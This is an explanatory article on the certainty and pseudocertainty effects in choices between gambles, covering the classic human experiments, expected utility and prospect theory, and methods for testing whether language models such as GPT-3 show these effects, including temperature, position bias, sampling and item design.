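# Certainty and pseudocertainty effects in language models' choices between gambles

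## What the certainty and pseudocertainty effects are

The certainty effect is the tendency, in choices between gambles, to give a sure outcome more weight relative to a near-certain one than the difference in probability warrants. The best-known demonstration is a pair of questions that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. One question offered a sure gain of 3,000 or an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% of respondents took the sure 3,000. The other divided both probabilities by four, offering a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000, and 65% took the 20% chance.

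The prizes were the same in both questions, and so was the ratio of the probabilities, since 4,000 was always four-fifths as likely as 3,000. The questions differed only in the size of the probabilities, and therefore in whether one option was certain. In the related pseudocertainty effect, a chooser treats an outcome as certain when it is certain only if an earlier, uncertain stage turns out well. Psychologists found both effects in people. Since 2022, researchers have asked the same kinds of questions of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

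### Why the scaling should not matter

The simplest way to value a gamble is by its expected value, the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. An 80% chance of 4,000 has an expected value of 3,200, compared with 3,000 for the sure option. Dividing both probabilities by four reduces the expected values to 800 and 750. Someone who cared only about expected value would choose the chance of 4,000 both times.

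Most people turn down the extra 200 in the first question, a preference economists call risk aversion. This isn't odd, since the fourth thousand may be worth less to them than each of the first three. Expected utility allows for this by replacing each payoff with its worth to the chooser, written u. If that worth grows with the square root of the money, 3,000 is worth about 54.8 and 4,000 about 63.2. An 80% chance of 4,000 is then worth about 50.6, less than the sure 3,000.

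What expected utility does not allow is a change of mind after the scaling. Set the worth of winning nothing at zero, which is harmless because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. Preferring the sure option then means the first line below, and multiplying both sides by 0.25 gives the second:

u(3,000) > 0.80 × u(4,000)

0.25 × u(3,000) > 0.20 × u(4,000)

The second line means that the chooser prefers the 25% chance of 3,000. It follows from the first line for any u, so no degree of risk aversion can produce the 1979 majority pattern. The chooser with square-root utility takes the safer option in both questions (13.7 against 12.6 after the scaling), and the one who maximises expected value takes the riskier option in both.

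The algebra relies on the independence axiom, which says that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, must not change which is preferred. Here the third gamble is a certainty of winning nothing, and each original option makes up a quarter of its mixture. The axiom is one of four from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences satisfy all four behaves as if maximising expected utility. Researchers now use the same principle to test AI systems. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), for example, includes lottery pairs whose probabilities differ only by a common factor, because expected utility requires the same preference in both.

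A single answer therefore cannot show a certainty effect; the evidence is the change in choices between the two problems. Taking the sure 3,000 is ordinary risk aversion, and so is taking the safer option every time. If every respondent in 1979 had followed expected utility without error, 80% would have chosen the safer option both before and after the probabilities were scaled down. Instead, the share fell from 80% to 35%, a drop of 45 percentage points.

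The common-ratio effect is economists' broader term for a shift toward the riskier option when all the winning probabilities shrink by the same factor, whether or not any option was certain to begin with. Someone might be torn between a 90% chance of winning 1 and a 60% chance of winning 2, but clearly prefer the larger prize once the chances fall to 60% and 40%. In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2024) defines the certainty effect as the special case in which one option starts out certain. He notes that the reversal in this case may come from a disproportionate liking for certainty, or from a sensitivity to risk that fades steadily as winning becomes less likely, with nothing special happening at 100%. The 1979 pair alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

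Economists disagree about how much of the human pattern is noise in people's answers. But *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) cites a survey that found evidence consistent with the common-ratio effect in 78% of 143 studies.

The reversal is a departure from expected utility theory, but calling it irrational requires a further argument. Expected utility is the prevailing theory of how one ought to choose, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists attitudes to risk among four major challenges to the claim that it covers all rational preferences. A chooser who cares about certainty for its own sake violates the independence axiom, and some philosophers think that can be rational.

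### Decision weights

Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is prospect theory. For a gamble with one prize, it multiplies the value of the prize, v, by a decision weight, w, which is how much the stated probability counts in the choice and may differ from the probability itself. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) set w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. They propose that, between these two points, the weight is higher than the probability when the probability is small, and lower when it is moderate or high. A sure gain therefore has a weight of 1 and an 80% chance has a weight below 0.8, so raising the chance from 80% to 100% increases the weight by more than 0.2.

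Some made-up numbers show how this produces a reversal. Suppose an 80% chance has a weight of 0.70, a 25% chance 0.28 and a 20% chance 0.24, and money is worth its face value, so the curvature of utility has no effect. In the first problem, the sure option scores 3,000 and the gamble scores 0.70 × 4,000 = 2,800, so the chooser takes the sure option. In the scaled problem, the safer option scores 0.28 × 3,000 = 840 and the riskier one scores 0.24 × 4,000 = 960, so the chooser switches to the riskier option.

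Under expected utility, the ratio of the larger prize's weight to the smaller prize's is 0.80 in both problems. With these decision weights, it is 0.70 in the first problem and about 0.86 (0.24 divided by 0.28) in the second. A chooser switches from the safer option to the riskier one when v(3,000)/v(4,000) lies between those two figures. If value is proportional to money, that ratio is 0.75, so the switch occurs. A chooser who values the two prizes almost equally, with a ratio of 0.95 for example, takes the safer option both times despite the distorted weights.

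So even if the theory is right, many individuals will show no reversal. According to Tversky and Kahneman, the theory requires only that a person who is indifferent in the unscaled problem prefer the riskier option in the scaled one. For a group, it implies a shift toward the riskier option. A tester who finds no reversal on a single pair of gambles has therefore learned little about the weights, because the prizes may have been outside the range where a reversal would occur.

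Certainty makes losses seem worse, just as it makes gains more attractive, so the certainty effect can lead people to gamble rather than play safe. Tversky and Kahneman also asked about an epidemic, and most respondents found a sure loss of 75 lives worse than an 80% chance of losing 100. When the probabilities were cut to a tenth, most preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. The extra weight people give to the end of the probability scale may also affect how they choose protection against harm, where a zero-risk preference means preferring to remove one risk entirely over a larger reduction in total risk.

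### Sure only if the first stage goes well

The 1981 article also contains the standard demonstration of pseudocertainty, three problems with prizes of $30 and $45. Tversky and Kahneman gave each problem to a different group. They told each group that one participant in ten, picked at random beforehand, would play for real money, and they decided the outcomes of the gambles by drawing a ball from a bag in front of the respondents.

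One problem offered a choice between $30 for sure and an 80% chance of $45. Another added a first stage, with a 75% chance that the game would end with nothing and a 25% chance that the player would reach that same choice. Players had to choose before the game began. The third problem had a single stage with the same overall probabilities, offering a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45.

| Version | Safer option | Riskier option | Share taking the safer option |
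|---|---|---|---|
| Final stage alone (77 people) | $30 for sure | 80% chance of $45 | 78% |
| Staged (85 people) | $30 for sure, after a 25% first stage | 80% chance of $45, after a 25% first stage | 74% |
| Reduced (81 people) | 25% chance of $30 | 20% chance of $45 | 42% |

The fall from 78% to 42% is the certainty effect again, with cash at stake. The new finding is in the middle row. The staged and reduced versions give every prize the same probability, yet 74% took the safer option in the staged version and only 42% did in the reduced one. With groups of this size, chance alone would typically shift such a difference by about 7 points, so the 32-point gap is hard to attribute to chance. The 4-point gap between the staged version and the final stage alone could easily be due to chance.

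Respondents answered as though they had already reached the second stage. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people ignore a stage when every option gives the same result if that stage goes badly, and the stated probabilities assume that it has gone well. Kahneman and Tversky call ignoring what the options share the "isolation effect". People then focus on "$30 for sure", although the player has only one chance in four of collecting it.

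A causal condition can produce the pseudocertainty effect as well as an explicit sequence of stages can. In another version of the epidemic question, lives were at risk only if a particular virus carried the disease, which had a probability of 10%. If it did, one programme would lose 75 lives for sure and the other had an 80% chance of losing 100. Respondents were therefore choosing between a 10% chance of losing 75 lives and an 8% chance of losing 100, but their preferences matched those for a choice between a sure loss of 75 and an 80% chance of losing 100.

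Tversky and Kahneman regard pseudocertainty as the more serious of the two departures, and their argument is good. The final stage alone and the reduced version are different gambles, so a person who values certainty can defend choosing differently in each. But the staged and reduced versions differ only in how they are described. To defend choosing differently in those two, a person has to reject the reduction of compound lotteries, the rule that a staged gamble is worth the same as the one-stage gamble obtained by multiplying its probabilities.

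Comparisons between groups don't show how many individuals switch, but a note to the article reports on a further 205 people who answered all three problems, in varying orders and with no money at stake. Of these, 85 (41%) chose the sure $30 in the final stage alone and the riskier option in the reduced version, which is the certainty pattern. Another 24 (12%) switched the opposite way, and nearly half (96, or 47%) did not switch. Between the staged and reduced versions, 83 people switched in the direction of pseudocertainty and 21 against it. Both effects are large and mostly in one direction.

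That note also matters for language models because experimenters normally offer them imaginary prizes. Of the 205 people with no money at stake, 54% took the sure $30, compared with 78% of the group that might be paid. The difference between problems remained, at 30 points without payoffs and 36 with them. Imaginary prizes therefore changed how cautious people were more than they changed the size of the certainty effect. Foster (2026) observes in *Do Language Models Mix?* that it is an open question whether a language model treats a prize as hypothetical at all.

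### What counts as a model's choice

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. If the prompt describes two gambles labelled A and B and asks for a letter, the model's "choice" can mean the probability it gives to each letter at that point.

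The formula has one adjustable setting, called temperature. With s for a token's score and T for the temperature, the probability of answering A is

P(A) = exp(s(A)/T) ÷ the sum of exp(s/T) over all tokens in the vocabulary

and the comparison between the two labels reduces to

ln[P(A)/P(B)] = (s(A) − s(B)) ÷ T

When the model answers only A or B, the left-hand side is the log-odds of A, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that the equation has the same form as a standard economic model of choice, in which each option has a utility plus random noise. Economists have to infer people's utilities from many decisions, but researchers can read the corresponding scores directly from a language model whose internals are open to inspection.

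Temperature changes how often the program picks the higher-scoring label, but not which label scores higher. If A scores 1 higher than the other label, the program picks A in 73% of draws at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the top-scoring token.

The sampling temperature can create or hide an apparent certainty effect. If the logit gap in favour of the safer option is 3 in the original problem and 1 after the scaling, a model at a temperature of 1 chooses that option 95% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second. At a temperature of zero it chooses the safer option every time in both, so the shift disappears from the data. If the gap instead moves from 0.1 in favour of the safer option to 0.1 against it, the share choosing that option only falls from 52% to 48% at a temperature of 1, but at zero it falls from 100% to 0%. A reported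 reversal therefore means little unless the temperature is reported too.

Many companies do not reveal their models' scores. Researchers then ask the same question many times, each in a fresh conversation so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones, and count how often the model chooses each option. This frequency is an estimate of the probability, subject to sampling error. In experiments on simple games, Foster collected 120 replies per decision problem from each commercial model, which gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way when the true share is one half. He collected 480 from each model he could run on his own hardware, which reduced the margin to 4.5 points.

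What an answer represents also depends on how developers trained the model. They train a base model only to predict text, not to answer questions, so an experimenter usually gives it an unfinished line, such as "I choose Option", and records which letter is likely to follow. An instruction-tuned model is also trained to follow instructions, so it will usually answer a direct question with the letter requested. A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Some models, including the open models in Foster's experiments, can run with reasoning on or off.

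With reasoning off, the model can reply with a single token, which Buchanan and Foster compare to fast, intuitive judgement in people. With reasoning on, the model may write out an expected-value calculation before it gives the letter of its choice, and that calculation may already determine the answer. The letter's probability then depends on that one chain of reasoning, so the experimenter has to sample many complete replies, including the reasoning, to estimate how often the model picks the sure option overall.

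None of this establishes that a preference lies behind the answer. Buchanan and Foster argue that a model can reason well and still choose in ways that reveal no stable preference. In their tests, models choosing between investments ranked the options consistently and almost always favoured clear improvements in return and risk, so Buchanan and Foster think it broadly reasonable to treat models as having measurable preferences. But moving an option within the list, or adding a third option worse than both of the others, could change how strongly a model favoured it.

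In a starker case from Foster's game experiments, the payoffs gave no reason to favour either action, and the model Gemma 4, with reasoning on, picked the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies. Foster listed each action first in half of the prompts, so the pooled share was 50%, even though the model was neither indifferent nor choosing at random. A share of answers describes what a model does with a given set of prompts at given settings, so claiming that the model wants the sure $30 requires a different kind of evidence.

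## Choosing gamble pairs that test for a certainty effect

Economists test for a certainty effect with two standard kinds of question pair, common-ratio and common-consequence. The 1979 questions about 3,000 and 4,000 are a common-ratio pair. In a common-consequence pair, both options in each problem give a shared outcome with the same probability, and the two problems differ only in what that outcome is.

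The result can depend on which pair a tester picks. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave GPT-3 both kinds of pair. Its choices shifted in the same direction as people's on one kind and in the opposite direction on the other.

### The two standard designs

*Should I State or Should I Show?* uses the same notation for both designs. H is a high prize, M is a smaller one, and p and r are probabilities between 0 and 1.

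| Question | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | M for certain | H with probability p |
| Mixed | M for certain | H with probability pr, M with probability 1 − r, otherwise nothing |
| Scaled | M with probability r | H with probability pr |

A common-ratio test compares the sure question with the scaled one. In the 1979 pair, p is 0.8 and r is 0.25. A common-consequence test compares the mixed question with the scaled one. Kahneman and Tversky's example offered 2,400 for sure, or a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The matching scaled question offered a 34% chance of 2,400 or a 33% chance of 2,500. Under expected utility, preferring the sure 2,400 means the first line below, and subtracting 0.66 × u(2,400) from both sides gives the second:

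u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.66 × u(2,400)

0.34 × u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500)

The second line is a preference for the safer option in the scaled question, so someone who takes the sure 2,400 and then the 33% chance of 2,500 violates expected utility theory, whatever their attitude to risk.

Both designs keep the prizes fixed, but each lets something besides certainty vary. The common-ratio design scales down both winning probabilities by the same factor, which also shrinks the gap in expected value between the 1979 options from 200 to 50. The common-consequence design keeps that gap at 9, with expected values of 2,409 and 2,400 in one problem and 825 and 816 in the other. However, it changes the complexity of the options, because the mixed question offers a choice between a gamble with three possible results and a guaranteed sum.

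The choice of p and r matters even with human respondents. For *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang chose values they expected to produce different patterns. With p = 0.8 and r = 0.25, they expected a common-ratio effect but no common-consequence effect. With both at 0.5, they expected strong reverse effects, with people gambling when the alternative was sure and playing safe after the scaling. People made these choices, and the language models in the study only tried to predict them. A model that shifts the "wrong" way on one pair of gambles may therefore be doing what people do on that pair.

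### A ladder from certain to unlikely

Neither design can separate certainty from near-certainty by itself, because both examples go straight from a sure prize to a chance of about one in three or one in four. Reddinger distinguishes two explanations that would both fit such a result: the whole shift in preference might happen between 100% and 99%, or it might build up as winning becomes less likely.

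Experiments on people's choices near 100% disagree about whether certainty has a special effect. *Uncertainty Equivalents* reports that expected utility does well away from certainty but fails near it for about 40% of subjects. A direct preference for certainty is the best simple account of its data, ahead of prospect theory's decision weights. *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty* (2020), which used lotteries from across the whole probability range, found that violations in the opposite direction were much more common than the certainty effect, even slightly away from certainty. A tester therefore can't assume that people treat certainty specially, let alone that models do.

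The remedy is to ask the common-ratio question at several values of r, most of them near the top of its range. The table below lists such questions, using the 1979 prizes. The last three columns each describe a hypothetical chooser. Each figure in them is the weight the chooser gives to the chance of 4,000 divided by the weight given to the chance of 3,000. The chooser takes the riskier option when this figure exceeds v(3,000)/v(4,000).

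| r | Chance of 3,000 | Chance of 4,000 | Expected utility | Extra weight on certainty only | Smooth decision weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 79.2% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 76% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 72% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The chooser in the fifth column gives a sure prize full weight and every uncertain prize nine-tenths of its probability. The chooser in the last column uses the economist Drazen Prelec's common formula for decision weights, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^0.65). A tester who asked only the top and bottom questions would see both choosers shift toward the riskier option. On the full ladder, the fifth-column chooser makes the entire shift on the first step, while the last-column chooser keeps shifting all the way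 to the bottom.

A shift concentrated between 1 and 0.99 therefore points to a certainty effect, while a gradual one points to a general common-ratio effect. The distinction is partly a matter of degree, because even the smooth formula gives a 99% chance a weight of only about 0.95. The last percentage point of probability thus adds nearly five percentage points of weight, and about a seventh of the total climb falls on the first step. A tester should report the share of the shift that falls on that step and compare it with the benchmark for smooth weights, roughly one-seventh.

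A model that always gives the same answer to the same question is also harder to test, because it can switch at only one point on the ladder, and that point depends on the prizes as well as the weights. Suppose money is worth its face value and the safer prize is 2,800 instead of 3,000, so that the threshold is 0.70. The chooser with smooth weights now switches between r = 1 and r = 0.99, which looks exactly like a certainty effect, while the chooser who actually favours certainty takes the riskier option throughout. If the safer prize is 3,040, the threshold is 0.76. The smooth chooser then switches between r = 0.95 and r = 0.90, and the chooser who favours certainty switches on the first step.

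Experimenters can avoid this problem by repeating the ladder with different safer prizes and finding, for each r, the prize at which the model changes its answer. Under expected utility, this prize is the same at every r. Smooth weights would move it from about 2,740 to 3,530 in stages, and extra weight on certainty alone would move it from 2,880 to 3,200 in a single step. Echenique and Tserenjigmid discuss a similar method for people, called paired valuation, in which respondents state how much an option is worth to them instead of choosing between two. The researchers who proposed it concluded that there was no support for a systematic common-ratio effect.

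They turned to valuations because random error in choices can look like a common-ratio effect. If a chooser maximises expected utility but makes errors of constant size, the difference in expected utility between the options shrinks in proportion to r, and so do the log-odds of choosing the safer one. A chooser who takes the safer option 95% of the time at r = 1 would take it 94.9% of the time at r = 0.99 and 68% of the time at r = 0.25, even with no preference for certainty. This kind of error can explain much of a shift over the whole ladder but almost none of a drop on the first step, which is a good reason to include that step.

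Nobody appears to have published a test of a language model with steps like these, although one may exist. *Should I State or Should I Show?* reports a human experiment with a similar step, in which the second half of the questions replaces the sure prize with a 95% chance. But p and r change at the same time, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of removing certainty. Adding such a step to an existing pair also requires scaling both probabilities by the same factor. If the chance of 3,000 drops from 100% to 99%, the chance of 4,000 has to drop from 80% to 79.2%, because leaving it at 80% would make that gamble slightly better relative to the other option.

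### GPT-3 on the original problems

GPT-3 is long out of date, but Binz and Schulz's 2022 preprint on it is still useful because it prints every prompt with the probability of every answer. They used Davinci, the largest version, with 175 billion parameters. Each prompt described two options labelled F and J and ended with the word "Option". Binz and Schulz recorded the probability of F at a temperature of 1 and balanced the order in which the options appeared. In the pairs below, F is always the riskier option. They then compared the log-odds of F in two matched problems.

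| Pair | Riskier option, first problem | Riskier option, scaled problem | Change in log-odds | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-consequence, sure gain of 2,400 | 0.205 | 0.386 | +0.89 | Same direction |
| Common-ratio, sure gain of 3,000 | 0.280 | 0.223 | −0.30 | Opposite direction |
| Common-ratio, sure loss of 3,000 | 0.690 | 0.377 | −1.30 | Same direction |
| Common-ratio, 90% chance of gaining 3,000 | 0.060 | 0.493 | +2.73 | Same direction |

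The first row is the question about 2,400 and 2,500. GPT-3 became more willing to gamble once the safer option was no longer sure, as people do. The second row is the 1979 pair, on which people's log-odds of taking the riskier option rose by about 2.0. GPT-3's fell. (It favoured the gamble, at 0.668, when the same 80% chance and sure 3,000 came after an uncertain first stage.)

For the third row, Binz and Schulz turned the same prizes into losses. GPT-3 preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000, but it preferred the option with the smaller loss when the chances of both losses were scaled down. People shift the same way. GPT-3's favoured option changed only on this pair out of the four. On the gain pairs, its probability of choosing the riskier option stayed below one half in both problems, so at a temperature of zero it would have taken the safer option every time and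 no shift would have appeared.

The biggest change, in the last row, came from a pair with no sure option. The first choice was between a 90% chance of 3,000 and a 45% chance of 6,000, and the second offered the same prizes at 0.2% and 0.1%. Distorted weights aren't needed to explain GPT-3's answers to the second choice, even though the change looks like a large common-ratio effect without certainty. The chances in that choice are so small that an expected-utility chooser with constant error would be close to indifferent, at 0.498, and GPT-3's figure was 0.493.

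By the same calculation, constant error would have raised the probability of choosing the riskier option in the 1979 pair from 0.280 to 0.441, which would have looked like a human common-ratio effect, but GPT-3's probability fell to 0.223. For the loss pair, error alone would have lowered the probability from 0.690 to 0.550, but it fell to 0.377. The common-consequence pair should show no change under constant error, because the difference in expected utility is the same in both problems. The shifts on these three pairs therefore need another explanation, although each figure comes from a single wording and might differ with another.

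Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 showed a certainty effect, and they kept that conclusion in the peer-reviewed version of their article (Binz and Schulz, 2023). There they define the effect as a preference for guaranteed outcomes "even when they have slightly lower expected values". Ordinary risk aversion also meets that definition. Under a stricter definition, which requires choices to change between matched problems, the result depends on the pair. GPT-3 shows the effect on the common-consequence pair and the loss pair, but not on the best-known pair.

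In 2023, *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* tested a later OpenAI model, text-davinci-003 of the GPT-3.5 generation, on the Allais paradox, the classic demonstration that people violate the independence axiom. The model also violated the axiom, but in the opposite direction, becoming more risk-averse where people become more risk-seeking. If the problem was a common-consequence pair, as in the best-known form of the paradox, this is the reverse of what the earlier Davinci did on the same design. The two tests used different models and may have used different prompts, so the contrast doesn't show what effect further training had. It does mean that a finding on one early GPT model can't be assumed to hold for another.

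### Faults that can produce or hide an effect

The main problem with famous gambles is that a model's training data may include discussions of them. Kahneman and Tversky's questions appear in textbooks and articles, usually with the majority answers and often with an explanation of why those answers are inconsistent. A model could reproduce the human pattern because it learned the majority answers, or answer consistently because it learned the explanation, without weighing any probabilities in either case. Even GPT-4's consistent answers to Allais problems may therefore not show that it weighed the probabilities.

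Binz and Schulz raise this concern about the short stories in their study, and their examples show that a model can answer a well-known puzzle correctly but fail when the puzzle is changed slightly. One puzzle asks which of four cards, showing A, K, 4 and 7, to turn over to test a rule. GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, but when Binz and Schulz listed the cards as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K. They also changed a familiar puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball so that it nonsensically said the bat cost a dollar more than the bat, and GPT-3 still gave the usual wrong answer of 10 cents.

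Binz and Schulz argue in the published article that their gambling tasks avoid the problem because a program generated them. That may hold for most of the 13,000 gambles they used to test GPT-3's general competence. It doesn't hold for their test of the certainty effect, because the prompts printed in the preprint use Kahneman and Tversky's amounts and probabilities.

Another fault is that the options can differ in their number of outcomes. In the common-consequence pair, GPT-3 first compared a guaranteed sum with a gamble that had three outcomes, then compared two gambles with two outcomes each. A model that avoids long or complicated options would favour the sure sum in the first problem, but this tendency would not favour either gamble in the second. Its choices would therefore shift in the same direction as under a certainty effect. The ladder has a milder version of this fault, because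 a sure 3,000 has one outcome and a 99% chance of 3,000 has two.

One control for the number of outcomes is an option that pays 2,990 or 3,010 with equal probability, against the same 80% chance of 4,000. It has two outcomes but no chance of paying nothing. If the model chooses it as often as the sure 3,000, the number of outcomes did not cause the shift. The wording of the sure option can also affect choices, so it is safest to write every option from one template.

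A gap in expected value that is too small or too large can spoil an item. In the common-consequence pair, the gap is 9 on a base of 2,400, or less than 0.4%. When the options are that close, a model with no real preference between them may choose one by its label or position. Buchanan and Foster found position bias most clearly when the two portfolios on offer were identical. If the gap is wide, a model that calculates expected values will pick the better gamble every time, and its answers will not reflect changes in the probabilities.

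*Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* reports such uniformity in a different Tversky and Kahneman problem, which asks whether to travel to a distant shop for a discount. People are more willing to travel when the discount is on a cheap item than on an expensive one. GPT-3.5 chose to travel in all 1,040 runs, 520 in each condition, so the planned statistic could not be calculated. An effect of zero in such data does not show whether the model would respond to the difference between conditions if the choice were closer.

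Some tests for a certainty effect do not separate it from ordinary risk aversion. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) tests language models by taking two risky options and replacing the one with the lower expected value with a sure payment of the same expected value. Suppose the original options are an 80% chance of 4,000 and a 75% chance of 4,000. Any sensible chooser takes the first. If a sure 3,000 replaces the second, a chooser who maximizes expected utility with a square-root utility function switches to it, despite having no certainty effect. These amounts are invented, but the problem is in the design, because making an option safer at the same expected value gives any risk-averse chooser a reason to prefer it. A switch shows a certainty effect only if the chooser would otherwise be neutral about risk.

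The word "independence" can cause a similar confusion. Of the six requirements that Buchanan and Foster checked, models did worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives. That requirement is about adding a third option to a choice, whereas the independence axiom is about mixing gambles, and a model could satisfy either one while violating the other.

### Generating fresh items

Generating the questions with a short program avoids most of these faults. The program takes a high prize H, a probability p of winning it, and the ratio k of the safer option's expected value to the riskier one's. The safer prize is M = k × p × H. Scaling both probabilities by the same factor leaves k unchanged, so the relative gap in expected value is the same at every step of the ladder. In the 1979 pair, k is about 0.94.

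With H = 5,150, p = 0.70 and k = 0.95, the safer prize is 3,425 after rounding. The six questions are as follows.

| r | Chance of 3,425 | Chance of 5,150 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 70.0% |
| 0.99 | 99.0% | 69.3% |
| 0.95 | 95.0% | 66.5% |
| 0.90 | 90.0% | 63.0% |
| 0.50 | 50.0% | 35.0% |
| 0.25 | 25.0% | 17.5% |

Printing one decimal place throughout keeps the 69.3% from standing out. The amounts are unlikely to appear together in any textbook. The program should then vary all three inputs, with k running from below 1 to above it, say from 0.80 to 1.10. A model that maximises expected value will take the riskier option whenever k is below 1 and the safer one whenever k is above 1, at every value of r. A model that gives extra weight to certainty will switch to the safer option at a lower k when r = 1 than at any other value of r. Varying p matters because economists expect reversals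 in people at some values of p, and a result that holds only at p = 0.8 can't be generalised to other values.

Adding one question to the ladder allows a common-consequence test. With r = 0.5, the mixed question offers 3,425 for sure, or a gamble with a 35% chance of 5,150, a 50% chance of 3,425 and a 15% chance of nothing. Its partner is the ladder's row for 0.50. This design can also approach certainty gradually. Moving one percentage point from the shared chance of 3,425 to nothing, in both options, leaves a 99% chance of 3,425 against a gamble with a 35% chance of 5,150, a 49% chance of 3,425 and a 16% chance of nothing. Expected utility still requires the same choice, and because the difference in expected utility hasn't changed, constant error also predicts the same share of answers.

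Keeping the well-known prizes of 3,000 and 4,000 in the set helps check whether a model is relying on memory. Prizes of 3,435 and 4,580 have the same ratio, so a model that weighs the gambles should choose similarly with either pair. If it shows the human pattern with the original prizes but not the rescaled ones, it has probably recalled the answer.

The set also needs a few questions in which one option is plainly better, such as a 50% chance of 3,425 against a 35% chance of the same amount. Binz and Schulz found that the three smaller GPT-3 models did no better than chance across the 13,000 gambles, and in a model that performs that poorly, neither a shift nor the lack of one would mean much. Each question should go to the model separately. Reddinger notes that people who see many gambles in a list often treat the list as a single problem, in which taking every safe option can make the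 overall outcome certain.

A template can only produce variations on violations that economists already know. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024) describes procedures that search for new violations by generating sets of lotteries in which a pattern of choices would contradict expected utility. One family of examples mixes each of two lotteries with a sure amount that is worse than that lottery. The common-ratio effect is a special case in which both lotteries are mixed in the same proportion and their probabilities meet further conditions. Items outside that special case have no well-known answer for a model to recall.

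## Recording a model's choices and allowing for noise

Even with a well-chosen pair of gambles, a tester can reach the wrong conclusion by recording the answers badly or mistaking ordinary randomness for a certainty effect. Much of the evidence on recording comes from Buchanan and Foster, who had twelve models choose between investments with stated returns and risks. These were not Allais-type gambles, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the models answered in the same format, a single letter.

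### Label probabilities or repeated samples

If the tester can see a model's scores, one run of the prompt gives the probability of each label without sampling error. The tester has to find every token that counts as the label, because "A", "a" and "A" with a space in front are usually separate entries in the vocabulary. For Meta's Llama 3.1 models, Buchanan and Foster counted seven tokens as A and eight as B, and added up the probabilities within each group. Reading only one token per label would understate the probability of whichever label the model tends to write in another form.

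Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 put more than 99.9% of their probability on the labels A and B, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens. Its ratio of A to B therefore describes only the replies that begin with a label.

*Instructed to Bias* found that base models often responded to a question with more questions, so it compared the likelihoods of fixed candidate answers instead. A base model may also favour "Option 2" after the word "Answer:" whatever the question was, so the study adjusted each candidate's likelihood for its likelihood after "Answer:" alone.

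For closed models, the tester has to sample. Buchanan and Foster sent each question to the OpenAI and Anthropic models 20 to 50 times at a temperature of 1. That was enough because they pooled results over hundreds of questions, but it is too few for a single pair of gambles. With 20 replies per problem and true shares near one half, the difference between two problems has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points either way. With 400 replies per problem, the margin is about 7 points.

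### Answer only or reasoning first

The tester can ask for a letter alone or for reasoning followed by a letter. The reasoning has to come first to influence the choice, because a model generates text in order.

The tester must use the same response format for both problems. A model left free to decide whether to reason before answering might work through the scaled problem, whose percentages are less familiar, but answer the problem with the sure option immediately. If this difference in method changed the model's choices, the change could be mistaken for a certainty effect. The tester should report results with and without reasoning in separate columns.

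### Swapping the options

Many models favour an option because of where it appears. The remedy is to ask every question twice, with the options exchanged, and combine the log-odds of answering A:

preference = ½ × (log-odds of A in the first order − log-odds of A in the swapped order)

position bias = ½ × (log-odds of A in the first order + log-odds of A in the swapped order)

Suppose the log-odds of choosing A are 2.0 when A is the sure 3,000 and −0.8 when A is the gamble. The preference for the sure option is then 1.4, and the bias toward A is 0.6. Because A is listed first in both orders, this calculation removes the combined effect of any bias toward the letter and any bias toward the first position, but it cannot separate the two.

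Buchanan and Foster's appendix shows that position bias affects choices even when the two portfolios differ, although their main text says it does so only when the portfolios are identical. For seven open models, they counted how often the choice stayed in the same position after the portfolios were swapped, which means that position had decided it. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was plainly better. It happened in 14% of comparisons where a higher return came with more risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios had equal estimated utility. A test of the certainty effect needs close choices, and position bias is strongest in those.

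The bias also varies from question to question. For the smaller Qwen 3 model, it averaged 0.30 toward the first option on one set of questions and about 0.99 toward the second option on others. It would therefore be a mistake to measure the bias once and subtract it from every result.

Reasoning did not solve the problem either. When Buchanan and Foster told four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the bias grew in all four. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 it rose from 0.17 to 2.63, and in the smaller Qwen 3 it changed direction. These models reasoned because the prompt told them to, so the result may not hold for models trained specifically to reason.

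### Refusals and unusable replies

Some replies contain no choice. The model may decline to gamble, ask for more information or recommend neither option. Dropping these replies is harmless if they are rare and occur equally often in both problems. *Instructed to Bias* dropped fewer than 5% of one model's answers on the certainty questions. In Buchanan and Foster's study, about 3 to 4% of replies from the two Claude models were invalid.

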